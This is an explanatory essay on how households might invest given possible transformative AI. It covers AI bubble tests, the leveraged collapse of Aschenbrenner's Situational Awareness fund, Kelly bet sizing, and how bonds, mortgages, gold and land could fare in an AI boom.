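Shares in new technologies have fallen steeply before, even when the technology succeeded. British railway shares lost about two thirds of their value in the five years after their 1845 peak, though the lines carried traffic for generations. The Nasdaq Composite fell by 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015, even as the internet spread through the economy. The more diversified S&P 500 still fell by about half, but it regained its peak sooner, in 2007, shortly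 before another crash.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, review several ways of telling whether AI is in a bubble. One compares a share's price with an estimate of the profits it will bring. Another looks for explosive prices, which rise faster the higher they already are. A third looks for growth that keeps accelerating while prices swing up and down more and more quickly, a pattern that some researchers associate with crashes. None of these methods can settle whether AI is in a bubble, because a young company's profits can also grow explosively, and any estimate of future profits depends on guesses about competition.

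Wang and Chen propose a set of tests combining these methods, but they base their own verdict on a review of existing evidence. They find "localized bubble dynamics" in a useful technology. Leading chipmakers have high profits and identifiable customers, although some customers may be ordering twice what they need during shortages. Wang and Chen are more worried about private AI labs with very high valuations, speculative data-center projects, and small software companies whose products add little to somebody else's model.

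Under their test, data centers pay for themselves if each year's AI revenue covers the equipment's running costs, a fraction of its purchase price and a return for investors. Suppose the $755 billion that the five companies plan to spend in 2026 buys equipment that lasts five years, and investors want a 10 percent annual return. That equipment must then bring in about $227 billion a year, plus enough to cover electricity and wages. If it lasts only three years, the figure rises to about $327 billion, so a modest error in estimating how long chips last could turn a profit into a loss.

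According to Reuters, the Bank of England warned in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report that share prices still looked stretched on some measures and that problems in AI financing could spread. Huxiu mentions that the Bank for International Settlements has a similar concern about circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys its products. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is. These warnings describe how bad a fall could be but give little indication of when one might start.

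Wang and Chen also cite research by Greenwood and colleagues, which found that a crash became more likely after an industry's share prices rose sharply. Average returns were not necessarily low, however, because some industries kept rising. A household that avoids AI shares because they look like a bubble may therefore miss large gains, which could come in the scenario where it most needs them.

### Whether most listed companies will lose their value

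Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, wrote to investors on 24 November 2026, after a quarter in which the fund lost 65 percent. He predicts superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in 2028. He also predicts that most of today's companies will lose their value before then, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, adds that more than 400 companies in the S&P 500 may end up with little value.

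According to Huxiu's account of the letter, about $44 trillion of the $77 trillion that investors pay for American companies outside finance is for the skills of their staff and for intellectual property such as software and know-how. A superintelligent system could reproduce much of this cheaply for any competitor. If all $44 trillion disappeared, these companies would lose 57 percent of their value on average.

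The argument is plausible for a company whose main advantage is clever employees, such as a consultancy or a maker of routine business software. It is weaker for one that owns mines, power stations, railways, operating licenses or a famous brand, assets that rivals can't copy through intelligence alone. Superintelligence would also cut each company's wage bill. Profits would rise until new competitors forced prices down, though a company with few competitors might keep the savings.

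Part of the lost value might also reappear in the AI labs. The letter forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will together have yearly revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If they kept 30 percent as profit and investors paid 25 times profits, they would be worth $7.5 trillion, about a sixth of the missing $44 trillion. Aschenbrenner expects lab revenue to grow about fourfold a year, and one more year at that pace would raise their value to $30 trillion. But this assumes that the labs can keep their prices up, which Hoffmann-Burchardi doubts.

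Even if 400 companies did become nearly worthless, the S&P 500 might keep most of its value. Suppose those companies make up 30 percent of the index and their shares fall by four fifths. The index loses 24 percent, and the other hundred companies would have to rise by about 34 percent to make up for it. The loss would be much larger if the biggest companies were among the 400. The owner also misses any gains a company makes before it joins the index, and OpenAI is not in it.

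The letter makes a reasonable case that AI could destroy many old companies, but it gives investors little reason to accept the number or the date it predicts. Its forecasts extend recent trends for several years, and much of its data comes from AI companies describing themselves. Duprey reports that about half of the fund is in Anthropic, so Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in the outcome. Even a modest chance that the prediction is right is a reason to own shares in many kinds of companies, including those with scarce physical assets, and to avoid depending on the shares of a single employer.

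### Market weights or more in AI

A household can hold AI companies in proportion to their market value, or it can tilt towards them by holding more. Holding market weights makes sense for people who doubt they can tell which shares are mispriced, even if they believe some are. It also makes sense for people whose income would suffer about as much from AI as the average investor's.

People who tilt towards AI shares as a bet assume that the shares are too cheap. In Chen's 1 percent case, investors assume a 1 percent chance of a leap each year, and they already pay so much for protection against it that AI shares would earn less on average than other shares even if the true chance were 2 percent. AI shares would earn more only if the true chance were above about 3.1 percent. Believing that AI will be more important than other people think may therefore not be enough to make a profit.

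Tilting toward AI shares can still make sense as a hedge for someone like the translator, who stands to lose more from AI than most investors do. If the household moves $20,000 of its $200,000 from other shares into AI shares at Chen's prices, it gives up about $770 in each year without a leap. If the leap comes, it ends up about $24,000 better off than it would have been without the tilt, which covers less than two and a half years of the $10,000 annual fall in its spending. A tilt large enough to replace twenty years of lost pay would take most of the household's savings and leave it badly exposed to an AI bust.

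The bust matters because people could also lose their jobs in it. If AI shares fell by 60 percent and other shares by 25 percent, the same tilt would cost the household another $7,000. The engineer at an AI company could lose savings and a job at the same time, which is a good reason to hold less than the market weight in AI shares even if they are fairly priced.

A tilt also means deciding which companies count as AI companies. According to Duprey, Aschenbrenner favors Anthropic and makers of computer memory in his letter, but suggests that Nvidia could lose its advantage once AI can design its own chips. An investor who bought Nvidia as a bet on AI could predict the technology's progress correctly and still have chosen the wrong company.

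## Betting heavily or with borrowed money, and the problem of timing

In theory, anyone who expects transformative AI sooner than the market does, and is right, can profit when other investors come to agree. Users of AI forums have proposed ways to do this for years, and some of the ideas made good money. But people can be right about AI and still lose nearly everything if they bet too much, borrow to bet, or bet a few years too early.

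### What forum users proposed

The simplest idea was to buy shares in companies likely to build or supply AI. *We need a standard set of community advice*, a 2021 forum thread, argued that AGI sounds like a fairy tale to the average hedge fund manager, so the market was unlikely to have priced it properly. The original poster had put about $10,000 into Google, Microsoft and Facebook, in proportion to how many papers each had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Another user suggested the chip companies TSMC and ASML, since AGI would probably need a lot of computing power whoever built it.

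Some proposed buying call options on chip makers to get a bigger payoff from a small stake. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. If the share never rises above that price, the owner loses only what the option cost.

In a 2023 forum post, Chow and colleagues added two trades on interest rates. The first was to take out long-term loans at low rates before lenders demand more. The second was to short long-term bonds, which means borrowing bonds, selling them, and buying them back later, ideally for less. Ordinary investors can also buy funds that rise when bonds fall. Chow and colleagues estimated that a fund aiming for three times the opposite of each day's move in long-term Treasuries would gain 162 percent if yields rose by 3 percentage points.

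### How the advice turned out

Between early 2021 and autumn 2025, shares in Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Facebook's parent Meta all roughly doubled or more, while the S&P 500 rose by about two thirds. But Meta lost about three quarters of its value between September 2021 and November 2022. Nvidia lost about two thirds over much the same period, then rose more than tenfold in the next three years.

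Nvidia call options would have done better still, but only for people who bought them at the right time. The share price roughly halved in the year after November 2021, so one-year options to buy at the November price expired worthless. The same bet a year later would have made a very large profit.

Investors who bet against bonds were right that prices would fall. The 30-year real yield has risen by 1.7 percentage points since the end of 2022, enough to cut the price of a fund with a duration of 20 by about 29 percent. But one commenter found that borrowing shares in such a fund to sell them short cost between 4 and 6.44 percent a year. If the fee stayed in that range for nearly four years, it took roughly 16 to 25 percentage points of the 29 percent gain. And if ING's estimate holds for the whole period, AI caused only about a fifth of the rise in yields that made the bet profitable.

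The triple funds have a different problem, because they reset every day. If bonds rise by 2 percent one day and fall back to where they started the next, the fund loses 6 percent and then gains 5.9 percent, leaving it about half a percent down. Months of such swings can use up much of the gain from a correct forecast.

### Running out of money or time

In the 2021 thread, a professional share investor wrote that if AGI is twenty years away, it will have almost no effect on whether a share rises in the next five years. Other factors will decide that until the market takes AGI seriously. The investor advised people to ignore AGI when picking shares unless they expected it within ten years.

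That turned out to be too cautious. Investors were paying high prices for AI companies within about two years, long before AI had transformed the economy. A bet on AI shares can pay off as soon as other investors get excited. But those investors can also lose interest, and the bettor must still own the shares when their interest returns.

People who own shares outright can usually wait for prices to recover. Suppose the household with $200,000 borrows another $200,000 from its broker and buys $400,000 of AI shares. American rules let brokers lend up to half the purchase price, and many brokers then require the customer's own money to stay above 30 percent of the shares' value. After a 29 percent fall, the shares are worth $284,000, of which only $84,000 belongs to the household. The broker then makes a margin call, demanding more cash or the sale of some shares. The household has already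 lost 58 percent of its money, and if it has no other cash, it must sell at the reduced price. A mortgage is safer in this respect, since the lender can't demand repayment just because the borrower's shares have fallen.

People who buy options outright don't face margin calls, but their options expire. A share might cost $100 and have a volatility of 40 percent, meaning that its yearly return typically strays from the average by about 40 percentage points. With interest at 4 percent, the standard pricing formula values the right to buy that share for $150 in three years at about $18. If the share triples by then, the option pays $150, more than eight times its cost. If the share reaches only $140 by the third year and triples in the fourth, the option pays nothing. Forum users found that the longest options on sale ran for 39 months, so anyone with a longer forecast has to keep buying new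 ones.

Options also cost more when the share price is more volatile. At 80 percent volatility, which is common among smaller AI infrastructure companies, the same option costs about $44. If the share triples, the option pays 3.4 times its cost, hardly better than the share itself, which never expires.

Some long-term bets are hard to place. One forum user spent nearly two months trying to bet on short-term interest rates in December 2032, gradually offering better terms, but found nobody to take the other side. The user eventually settled for September 2029.

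The winnings must also arrive while they are still useful. If bond investors recognize the danger only a week before a catastrophe, people who bet against bonds will have almost no time to spend what they win. Some people in the 2021 thread wanted money for work on AI safety, so they needed it before AGI arrived. Others replied that shares might give their owners a claim on what AGI produces afterwards.

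A household worried about its pay is closer to the second case. It would need money for decades after a boom, so it doesn't have to sell at the right moment, as long as it still owns the shares when the boom comes. A bet against bonds suits it less well, because if frightened workers push safe interest rates down, as in Maresca's 2026 model, the bet loses money just as pay falls.

### How Situational Awareness nearly failed

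In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay predicting much faster progress in AI than most people expected, then founded the fund Situational Awareness to bet on that prediction. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reports early backing of roughly $225 million from investors including the founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund mostly invested in suppliers to the AI industry, including the data-center companies CoreWeave and Nebius, the memory makers SK Hynix and SanDisk, the power supplier Bloom Energy, and bitcoin miners that had switched to AI.

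According to The Free Press (2026), the fund also sold short software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit because Aschenbrenner expected AI to destroy their business. In the spring it had some protection against a fall in chip shares too. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) lists put options, which gain value when a share's price falls, on $8.46 billion of semiconductor holdings. That figure is the value of the shares the options covered, which is usually far more than the options cost.

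*On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) gives the returns of Aschenbrenner's fund as 67, 33 and 56 percent for the last three quarters of 2025, then 439 percent for 2026 before the crash. Days before the fund collapsed, Aschenbrenner reported the 439 percent figure to investors and asked them for more money, according to The Decoder.

Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the fund had by then borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. With that much debt, a fall of 20 to 25 percent in its holdings would have wiped it out. Many of its holdings fell by over 30 percent in July and the fund survived, so either the ratio didn't apply to the whole fund or the fund had sold a good deal of them before the worst of the fall.

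The fall began when investors lost confidence that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. At the same time, the software shares the fund had bet against rose about 30 percent, so it lost on those bets too. Banks demanded more collateral, and the fund sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet against those shares, expecting that it would have to sell.

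On Wednesday 29 July, Aschenbrenner tried to sell private holdings, including $3.5 billion of the fund's Anthropic stake, but the deal fell through. Before the market opened on Thursday, Ken Griffin's firm Citadel bought most of the public portfolio for more than 10 percent below market value. The fund used the cash to repay its lenders.

That day Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that the fund had lost 67 percent in July but was still up 80 percent for the year. He admitted that the fund had come unacceptably close to losing its investors' money for good, according to Sen and Saini (2026), who reported on the letter for Reuters. He compared events to a bank run and said the fund no longer had any borrowed money.

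News reports give somewhat inconsistent figures for the loss. About $10 billion remained after a 67 percent loss, which implies that the fund started July with roughly $30 billion and lost $20 billion. Several outlets report a peak of $45 billion and a loss of $35 billion, so they may be counting something other than investors' own money at the start of July. Fortune (2026) reported that the trading firm Jane Street, an early investor in Anthropic and CoreWeave, also lost money on its stake in the fund.

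### The Anthropic stake and the return to the market

The fund couldn't sell its Anthropic stake in a few days to raise emergency cash. It kept the stake but sold most of its public shares to Citadel at a discount, which left the stake as about half of the remaining fund. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) estimated the stake at $5 billion shortly before Anthropic listed its shares.

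The 65 percent third-quarter loss in Aschenbrenner's November letter was after fees, and it still left the fund up 88.5 percent for the year to September. This is consistent with the earlier figures, since a gain of 439 percent turns $100 into $539 and a 65 percent loss reduces that to about $189. But Anthropic was still private in September, so part of the 88.5 percent depends on an estimate of the stake's value. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026), which cites the letter, about 70 percent of the portfolio was in public shares and 30 percent in private companies after the listing.

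The fund was soon buying again. 晓静 puts its disclosed holdings at $1.58 billion on 30 September. More than $440 million of that was in SharonAI, an Australian cloud company whose shares fell by 58 percent in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026). Nobody outside the fund knows whether it still owned the shares when they fell. If it did, it lost about $255 million, or 2.5 percent of a $10 billion fund. SharonAI fell much further than most of the July holdings did, but the position was small and the fund had no lenders to repay.

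The fund stopped borrowing and short selling, and Aschenbrenner is looking for a chief risk officer. Dina quotes the new rule from the letter: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never". JPMorgan withdrew its lending after the July crisis, but in November Aschenbrenner was already talking to banks about borrowing again, though nothing was final.

### The mathematics of how much to bet

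Betting too much loses money even if no lender calls in a loan. Suppose an investment either gains 50 percent or loses 30 percent each year, with equal odds, while cash earns nothing. Its average return is 10 percent. After one good year and one bad year, $100 invested becomes $105. An investor who borrows to double the bet gains 100 percent in the good year and loses 60 percent in the bad one, so the same $100 becomes $80.

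For an investment whose price moves continuously, the long-run growth rate of wealth above what cash earns is approximately

$$G = L\mu-\tfrac{1}{2}L^2\sigma^2$$

where $L$ is the multiple of one's wealth invested, $\mu$ is the average yearly return above cash and $\sigma$ is the volatility. Doubling $L$ doubles the first term but quadruples the second. Growth is highest where one more dollar invested adds as much to the first term as to the second:

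$$L^*=\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

With an excess return of 10 percent and volatility of 40 percent, the best $L$ is 0.10/0.16, or 0.625, so someone with $100 would invest $62.50 and keep the rest in cash. The table gives the results of other choices, relative to holding only cash.

| Multiple of wealth invested | Long-run growth per year | Typical value of $100 after 10 years | Average value of $100 after 10 years |
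|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 2.3% | $126 | $137 |
| 0.625 | 3.1% | $137 | $187 |
| 1 | 2.0% | $122 | $272 |
| 1.25 | 0% | $100 | $349 |
| 2 | −12% | $30 | $739 |
| 3 | −42% | $1.50 | $2,009 |

The typical value is the one that half of investors would beat. At $L=2$, it shrinks by about 12 percent a year relative to cash, although the investment itself beats cash by 10 percentage points on average. The average value keeps rising because a few very lucky investors make enormous gains. The formula also assumes that the investor can adjust the position constantly and that prices never jump. In practice, prices can jump, and at $L=3$ a sudden fall of a third wipes out the investor's whole stake.

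Traders call the growth-maximizing size the Kelly bet, after John Kelly, who published the idea in 1956. The hedge fund manager Cliff Asness told The Free Press that the lesson of Situational Awareness was "You never go full Kelly". On these numbers, the fund probably bet well above the Kelly size. For $L=3$ to be the Kelly bet, the fund's holdings would have to beat cash by an average of 48 percent a year at 40 percent volatility, or 108 percent a year at 60 percent volatility.

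Aschenbrenner may have believed in returns like that. *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* (Knab, 2026) reports New York University finance professor Aswath Damodaran's argument that strong conviction leads investors to concentrate and borrow until a bad month can ruin them. Overconfidence about returns can make the formula's bet much too large. If the true excess return is 5 percent instead of the expected 10, someone who invests 0.625 of their wealth gets no extra growth. Many investors therefore bet half the Kelly amount or less. In the table, half the Kelly bet gives three quarters of the full bet's growth.

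Even the full Kelly bet is right only for someone with a risk aversion, $\gamma$, of 1. The standard formula divides the Kelly fraction by $\gamma$, so at $\gamma=4$ it drops to about 0.16, or $31,000 for the household with $200,000. The household could justify holding more if the investment pays most when its wages fall, or if its future pay is safe, but neither reason justifies holding anywhere near twice its savings.

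### Whether the early investors are still ahead

In Aschenbrenner's defense, people who joined the fund early probably still have far more than they put in. The table combines the returns from Varun and The Free Press with those in the fund's letters, on the assumption that all of them count fees the same way.

| Date | $100 invested in April 2025 | $100 invested in January 2026 | $100 invested in July 2026 |
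|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $346 | $100 | |
| End of May 2026 | $1,282 | $370 | |
| End of June 2026 | $1,868 | $539 | $100 |
| End of July 2026 | $624 | $180 | $33 |
| End of September 2026 | $653 | $188 | $35 |

Someone who invested in April 2025 had more than six times their money in September 2026, even after the crash. Someone who invested at the start of July 2026 needs a gain of about 186 percent to break even. A successful fund tends to attract most of its new money after its best years, so the return on a typical dollar invested can be much lower than the return on the earliest investments.

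Borrowing contributed to the early gains as well as the losses, so the gains were not all due to the forecast. Without borrowing, the fund would have grown more slowly, but no bank could have forced it to sell in July. The early investors are ahead partly because Citadel was willing to buy the portfolio in time. If it hadn't, and the losses had continued for another week, they might have lost nearly everything even with the same forecast.

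A better defense of seeking large payoffs is that a small stake in options limits the loss. If the household spends $2,000 on the $18 options described above, it loses at most $2,000 and gets about $17,000 if the share triples before they expire. Repeating this every three years for twelve years would cost $8,000 in total. The payoff wouldn't replace lost pay, since $17,000 covers less than two years of the $10,000 annual fall in spending in Chen's boom. But a household that was wrong about the date, the company or AI itself would still have almost all its savings. Situational Awareness held call options again by the end of September.

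### Tests for a proposed bet

A reader who is considering a bet on early AI can ask these questions before placing it:

- What must other investors come to believe, and by what date? If the bet has an expiry date, would it still pay if they changed their minds two years later than expected?
- How far could the price fall before somebody else could force a sale? Meta fell by about three quarters and Nvidia by two thirds before their later gains, so a bet that can't survive a fall of that size may not last long enough to be right.
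- How much does it cost to wait? For a short sale, add up the borrowing fees for the whole period. For options, add up the price of every renewal.
- Does the size still make sense if the expected return is half as high? If not, the bet depends on a number that nobody can estimate well.
- If the bet wins, will the owner need the money, and be able to spend it? An AI company's engineer may win when already rich, and a bet that pays only on the eve of catastrophe is nearly useless.
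- If the whole stake disappears in the same month as the owner's job, can the household still pay its bills?

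## Bonds, fixed-rate debt, gold and land

People who don't want to bet on AI often keep their money in government bonds, gold or property because these seem safe. In an investor letter of November 2026, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that all three could lose much of their value. Dina reports that a stock analyst posted the full letter online. According to Landymore (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless*, the letter puts the potential loss from superintelligence at $500 trillion, more than most estimates of the value of all the world's property. The forecast for bonds follows from simple arithmetic if growth accelerates sharply. The forecasts for gold and property also depend on how soon robots can dig, build and fly cheaply.

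### What higher real yields do to bonds

When yields rise from $y_0$ to $y_1$, a bond that makes a single payment in $T$ years loses this fraction of its price:

$$1-\left(\frac{1+y_0}{1+y_1}\right)^{T}$$

At a real yield of 3 percent, an inflation-protected bond that pays $100 in thirty years costs $41.20. If the yield rises to 5 percent, the price falls to $23.14 and the owner loses 44 percent. At 10 percent, the price is $5.73 and the loss is 86 percent.

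A common way to estimate a bond's loss is to multiply its duration, here about 29, by the rise in yield. This gives a loss of 58 percent for a rise of two percentage points and an impossible 204 percent for a rise of seven. The method works only for small changes, because each further rise in yields takes a percentage off a price that has already fallen.

| Inflation-protected bond, starting at a 3% real yield | Yield rises to 5% | Yield rises to 10% | Yield falls to 1% |
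|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, one payment | −4% | −12% | +4% |
| 5 years, one payment | −9% | −28% | +10% |
| 10 years, one payment | −17% | −48% | +22% |
| 30 years, one payment | −44% | −86% | +80% |
| 30 years, with 3% interest each year | −31% | −66% | +52% |

The last row is closest to the 30-year bonds the Treasury sells. They lose less because their owner gets some of the money back early.

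Under the Ramsey rule with γ = 1, a real yield of 5 percent would require investors to expect annual growth 2 percentage points higher than they do now, and a yield of 10 percent would require 7 points more. At the measured γ of 0.53, the increases are nearly 4 points and about 13. Investors would therefore have to expect a very strong boom for yields to reach the 5 percent that causes the 44 percent loss, and explosive growth for them to reach the 10 percent that causes the 86 percent loss.

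Educating Silicon doubts that interest rates would spike, because an AI that can create valuable resources by itself has no need to borrow from people, and because rates didn't rise during the Industrial Revolution. But the first point covers only the demand for loans, and rates can also rise because people are less willing to lend. The second point is weak evidence, because British output per person grew by less than 1 percent a year for most of that period, and the Ramsey rule would predict hardly any rise in rates from such slow growth.

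Inflation protection doesn't remove the risk. It guarantees that the $100 will buy in thirty years what $100 buys today, but it doesn't raise the payment when newer bonds offer a better return. An owner who holds the bond for the full thirty years gets what the government promised, but the same $41.20 would have grown to $178 at 5 percent or $719 at 10 percent.

That may not matter to someone who needs a fixed sum at a fixed date, but it matters a lot if wages fall during a boom and the household needs its savings after ten years. The bond would then have twenty years left, and at a real yield of 10 percent it would sell for $14.86, a loss of 64 percent in purchasing power. If the household had instead put the $41.20 into one-year bonds, and yields had jumped to 10 percent near the start, it would have about $107. Short bonds lose little when yields rise, and their owner can soon reinvest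 at the new rate.

### When long bonds gain

Long bonds do best when growth is weaker than expected. After the dot-com bubble burst, the 10-year TIPS yield fell from above 4 percent in early 2000 to about 2.4 percent at the start of 2003. If an AI bust lowered the 30-year real yield from 3 percent to 1 percent, the single-payment bond would gain 80 percent. The two-year bond would gain 4 percent, and its owner would then have to reinvest at the lower rate.

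The kind of bond matters too. In the autumn of 2008, investors desperate for cash sold TIPS, and the 10-year real yield roughly doubled to about 3 percent, while ordinary long-term Treasuries returned around 25 percent that year. In 2022, inflation drove central banks to raise rates, and long-term Treasuries lost roughly 30 percent while shares fell by about a fifth.

Long bonds could also gain in a boom with falling wages, as in Maresca's 2026 model, but under the Ramsey rule they would be among the worst assets to own. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, so a large holding of 30-year bonds is riskier than its reputation suggests. A household can reduce this risk by buying bonds that mature around when it expects to need the money, including some early ones in case its pay stops sooner than planned.

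### The fixed-rate mortgage as a hedge

A borrower with a fixed-rate loan is in the opposite position to the owner of a long bond. The payments stay the same, so the borrower gains when higher interest rates make those payments less valuable. For this reason, Chow and colleagues suggested taking out long-term loans as a trade.

Suppose the example household's $150,000 mortgage has twenty years left at 5 percent, so the household pays about $12,000 a year, and that government bonds also yield 5 percent. If real rates rise by two points and expected inflation doesn't change, bonds yield 7 percent. The household could then cover every remaining payment by investing $127,500 in bonds, so the burden of the debt has fallen by $22,500. If real rates rise by seven points instead, $89,900 is enough, and the burden has fallen by about $60,000, or 40 percent.

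The household gets this gain only if it has money to invest at the new rate. With its $200,000 in short bonds, it could set aside $89,900 for the mortgage and have roughly $110,000 left, before subtracting the small loss on the bonds. If it had instead put the $200,000 into 30-year single-payment bonds, they would be worth only about $28,000, and the loss would far exceed the gain on the mortgage.

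American mortgage borrowers can usually repay early without a penalty. If rates fall, they can refinance at the lower rate and avoid the loss they would take by betting against bonds. Lenders charge for this right. The rate on a new mortgage is usually about two percentage points above the 10-year Treasury yield, which would put it near 7 percent in December 2026. Borrowing $100,000 at 7 percent to hold Treasuries at 5 percent costs $2,000 a year before tax. People who borrowed at 3 percent in 2021 have the same hedge, but they earn more on the Treasuries than they pay on the loan.

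In Britain, most mortgages fix the rate for only two to five years. If the household's loan reset to 12 percent, its yearly payment would rise from $12,000 to about $20,100, so such a loan would add to the household's losses in a growth shock.

Inflation shrinks the real cost of fixed debt payments, but AI could make goods cheaper, which would raise it. If prices fell by 3 percent a year, each payment would cost the household 36 percent more in purchasing power after ten years. A central bank would normally try to prevent such a fall in prices.

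### The same loan after a job loss

If the household's pay falls from $40,000 to $30,000, the mortgage takes 40 percent of it instead of 30. If the pay stops and the household keeps spending $40,000 a year, its $200,000 lasts five years, ignoring interest. It would then still owe about $125,000.

Once a borrower misses enough payments, the lender can force a sale and claim the full balance, and the $60,000 gain disappears. The sale may also come at a bad time, because high interest rates tend to pull down house prices. A buyer who can afford $12,000 a year can borrow $150,000 over twenty years at 5 percent but only about $90,000 at 12 percent.

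Paying off the mortgage beforehand would leave the household with $50,000 and yearly costs of $28,000. The money would run out in under two years, but no lender could take the house. The advantage of keeping both the loan and the savings is that the household could still pay off the loan after losing its job, whereas it would find it very hard to borrow the money back without pay.

The advantage depends on where the savings are. If they are all in shares and an AI bust cuts them by 40 percent, the household has $120,000 left against a debt of $150,000. A fixed-rate loan is a reasonable hedge for people who could repay it from short bonds or cash. For people who need their monthly pay to cover it, the loan makes losing that income, the risk they most need protection from, more dangerous. Educating Silicon suggests that debt may be unusually attractive if existing money loses most of its relative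 value, but adds that borrowing is always dangerous.

### Gold and the asteroids

Aschenbrenner imagines an investor whose long bonds have been "wiped out" and who moves into gold. If AI makes it possible to mine asteroids in the early 2030s, he writes, "gold will become ample, and prices will collapse". Most headlines about the forecast left out the condition about asteroid mining.

The condition is demanding. People have mined about 216,000 tonnes of gold, and nearly all of it still exists. Mines add roughly 3,600 tonnes a year, less than 2 percent of that stock. The metal in iron meteorites typically contains around one gram of gold per tonne, no more than the ore in many mines on Earth. To match the gold output of Earth's mines, a space fleet would have to process about 3.6 billion tonnes of metal a year, more than all the iron ore people now mine annually. Even then, the world's stock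 of gold would grow by less than 4 percent a year.

Space missions are also slow. NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe took seven years to bring back about 120 grams of the asteroid Bennu. The Psyche probe left in 2023 and should reach a metal-rich asteroid in 2029, where it will only take measurements. Large cargoes could arrive in the early 2030s only if superintelligence came in 2028, on Aschenbrenner's schedule, and then built mines, refineries and spacecraft at enormous scale within a few years. Cheap robots mining low-grade ore on Earth seem a more immediate threat to the gold price.

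But the price could fall long before any new gold arrived. Gold pays no income, so it is worth only what later buyers will pay for it. If investors saw a 20 percent chance that gold would lose 90 percent of its value within ten years, and expected no change otherwise, the price should drop by about 18 percent immediately.

Higher real yields also threaten gold. At a real yield of 10 percent, keeping $10,000 in gold means giving up $1,000 a year in interest after inflation. In 2013, gold fell by 28 percent as the 10-year real yield rose by more than a percentage point. But gold can also rise when real yields are high. Its price more than doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, partly because central banks bought over 1,000 tonnes a year, even though real yields were much higher than in the previous decade. Demand for jewelry could also support the price if AI makes the world richer.

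Gold's record in past crises is mixed. Its price nearly tripled in 1973 and 1974, when inflation was high and American shares lost almost half their value. In 2008 it fell by about 30 percent between March and the autumn, as investors sold whatever they could, but finished the year slightly up. Gold lost about 85 percent of its purchasing power between its peak in January 1980 and its low in 1999. Those were mostly prosperous years with high real yields, roughly the conditions an AI boom would bring.

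The better argument for gold is that people may stop trusting financial promises. The investment firm Bridgewater argues that gold and real estate diversify against the weaknesses of purely financial assets. It gives the example of a saver in a war who can't exchange claims on future cash for critical goods, such as weapons, at a good price. A small holding may be enough for a household. One that keeps $10,000 of its $200,000 savings in gold would lose 4.5 percent of its savings if the gold price fell by 90 percent.

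### Why a fixed supply of land may not be enough

Educating Silicon describes land as the most obvious asset to keep its value after superintelligence, and advises readers to buy property because "it will never be so cheap again". Even if robots made ten times as many cars, meals and houses, the number of plots beside a particular beach would stay the same. People with ten times the income would bid against one another for those plots, and the price could rise about tenfold.

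But land must also compete with everything else that investors could buy. Its price roughly follows the same formula as a share's, with rent in place of dividends:

$$\frac{\text{yearly rent}}{r-g_R}$$

Here $g_R$ is the growth rate of rent after inflation. If the required return $r$ is 5 percent and rent grows by 2 percent a year, a plot that earns $10,000 a year is worth about $333,000. If economic growth then jumps from 2 to 10 percent, the required return rises to 13 percent with γ = 1. If rent also grows by 10 percent a year, the plot's price is still $333,000 at first and then rises by 10 percent a year. If rent keeps growing by only 2 percent, the price drops to $91,000, a loss of 73 percent.

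Land therefore holds its value in a growth shock only if people keep spending about the same share of their growing incomes on it. English farmland did not meet this condition in the late nineteenth century. Its supply was fixed and the country was getting richer, but railways and steamships brought in cheap American grain, and farm rents fell by around a quarter.

### City locations and robot builders

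Aschenbrenner expects something similar to happen to cities. *“AI神童”抛出五大惊人预测* (Cailian Press, 2026), a Chinese news agency's summary of the letter, gives the example of a New York skyscraper, which is expensive because of its location and the quality of the building. Robots would move industry to deserts, oceans and perhaps eventually off the Earth, so the city would matter less to the economy. Robot crews would also make a building of that quality much cheaper to replace.

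The second prediction is convincing for buildings. Nobody will pay $200,000 for an old house if robots can put up a better one on the next plot for $40,000. A $300,000 property whose land is worth $100,000 would then be worth $140,000.

But cheap construction can make the land itself more valuable. Suppose a finished tower sells for $100 million and costs $70 million to build. Ignoring profit, a developer can pay up to $30 million for the site. If robots cut the building cost to $20 million and the selling price stays the same, the site is worth $80 million. The price will stay that high only if planning rules or a shortage of sites limit how many more towers developers can build. If a city lets them build freely, tenants get most of the benefit and landowners may lose.

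The first prediction depends on why people value a location. Offices in many American city centers lost a third or more of their value after 2020, when staff began working from home, while house prices rose strongly. Locations valued for their office jobs would be at risk again if AI did the work, but people would still want to live near friends, good schools and the sea.

Land prices also depend on who receives the income from a boom. If wages fall while owners of AI get richer, the owners will bid up land in the best locations, but land in ordinary suburbs where office workers live may get cheaper. An office worker who owns land in such a suburb could lose pay and land value at the same time, so the land is a poor hedge.

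### Farmland, minerals and sites with power

Farmland has a steady use in growing food, but economic growth may add little to demand for it, because richer people don't eat much more and better crops and machines reduce the land needed to feed them. Solar power is the most likely source of a large rise in farmland's value, since developers often pay several times the typical American cropland rent of about $160 an acre. But a data center that uses one gigawatt around the clock would need only about 24,000 acres of panels, plus storage. A thousand of these would use about twice as much electricity as the United States does now, and their panels would cover less than 3 percent of American farmland. Only farmland near suitable power lines is therefore likely to gain much value.

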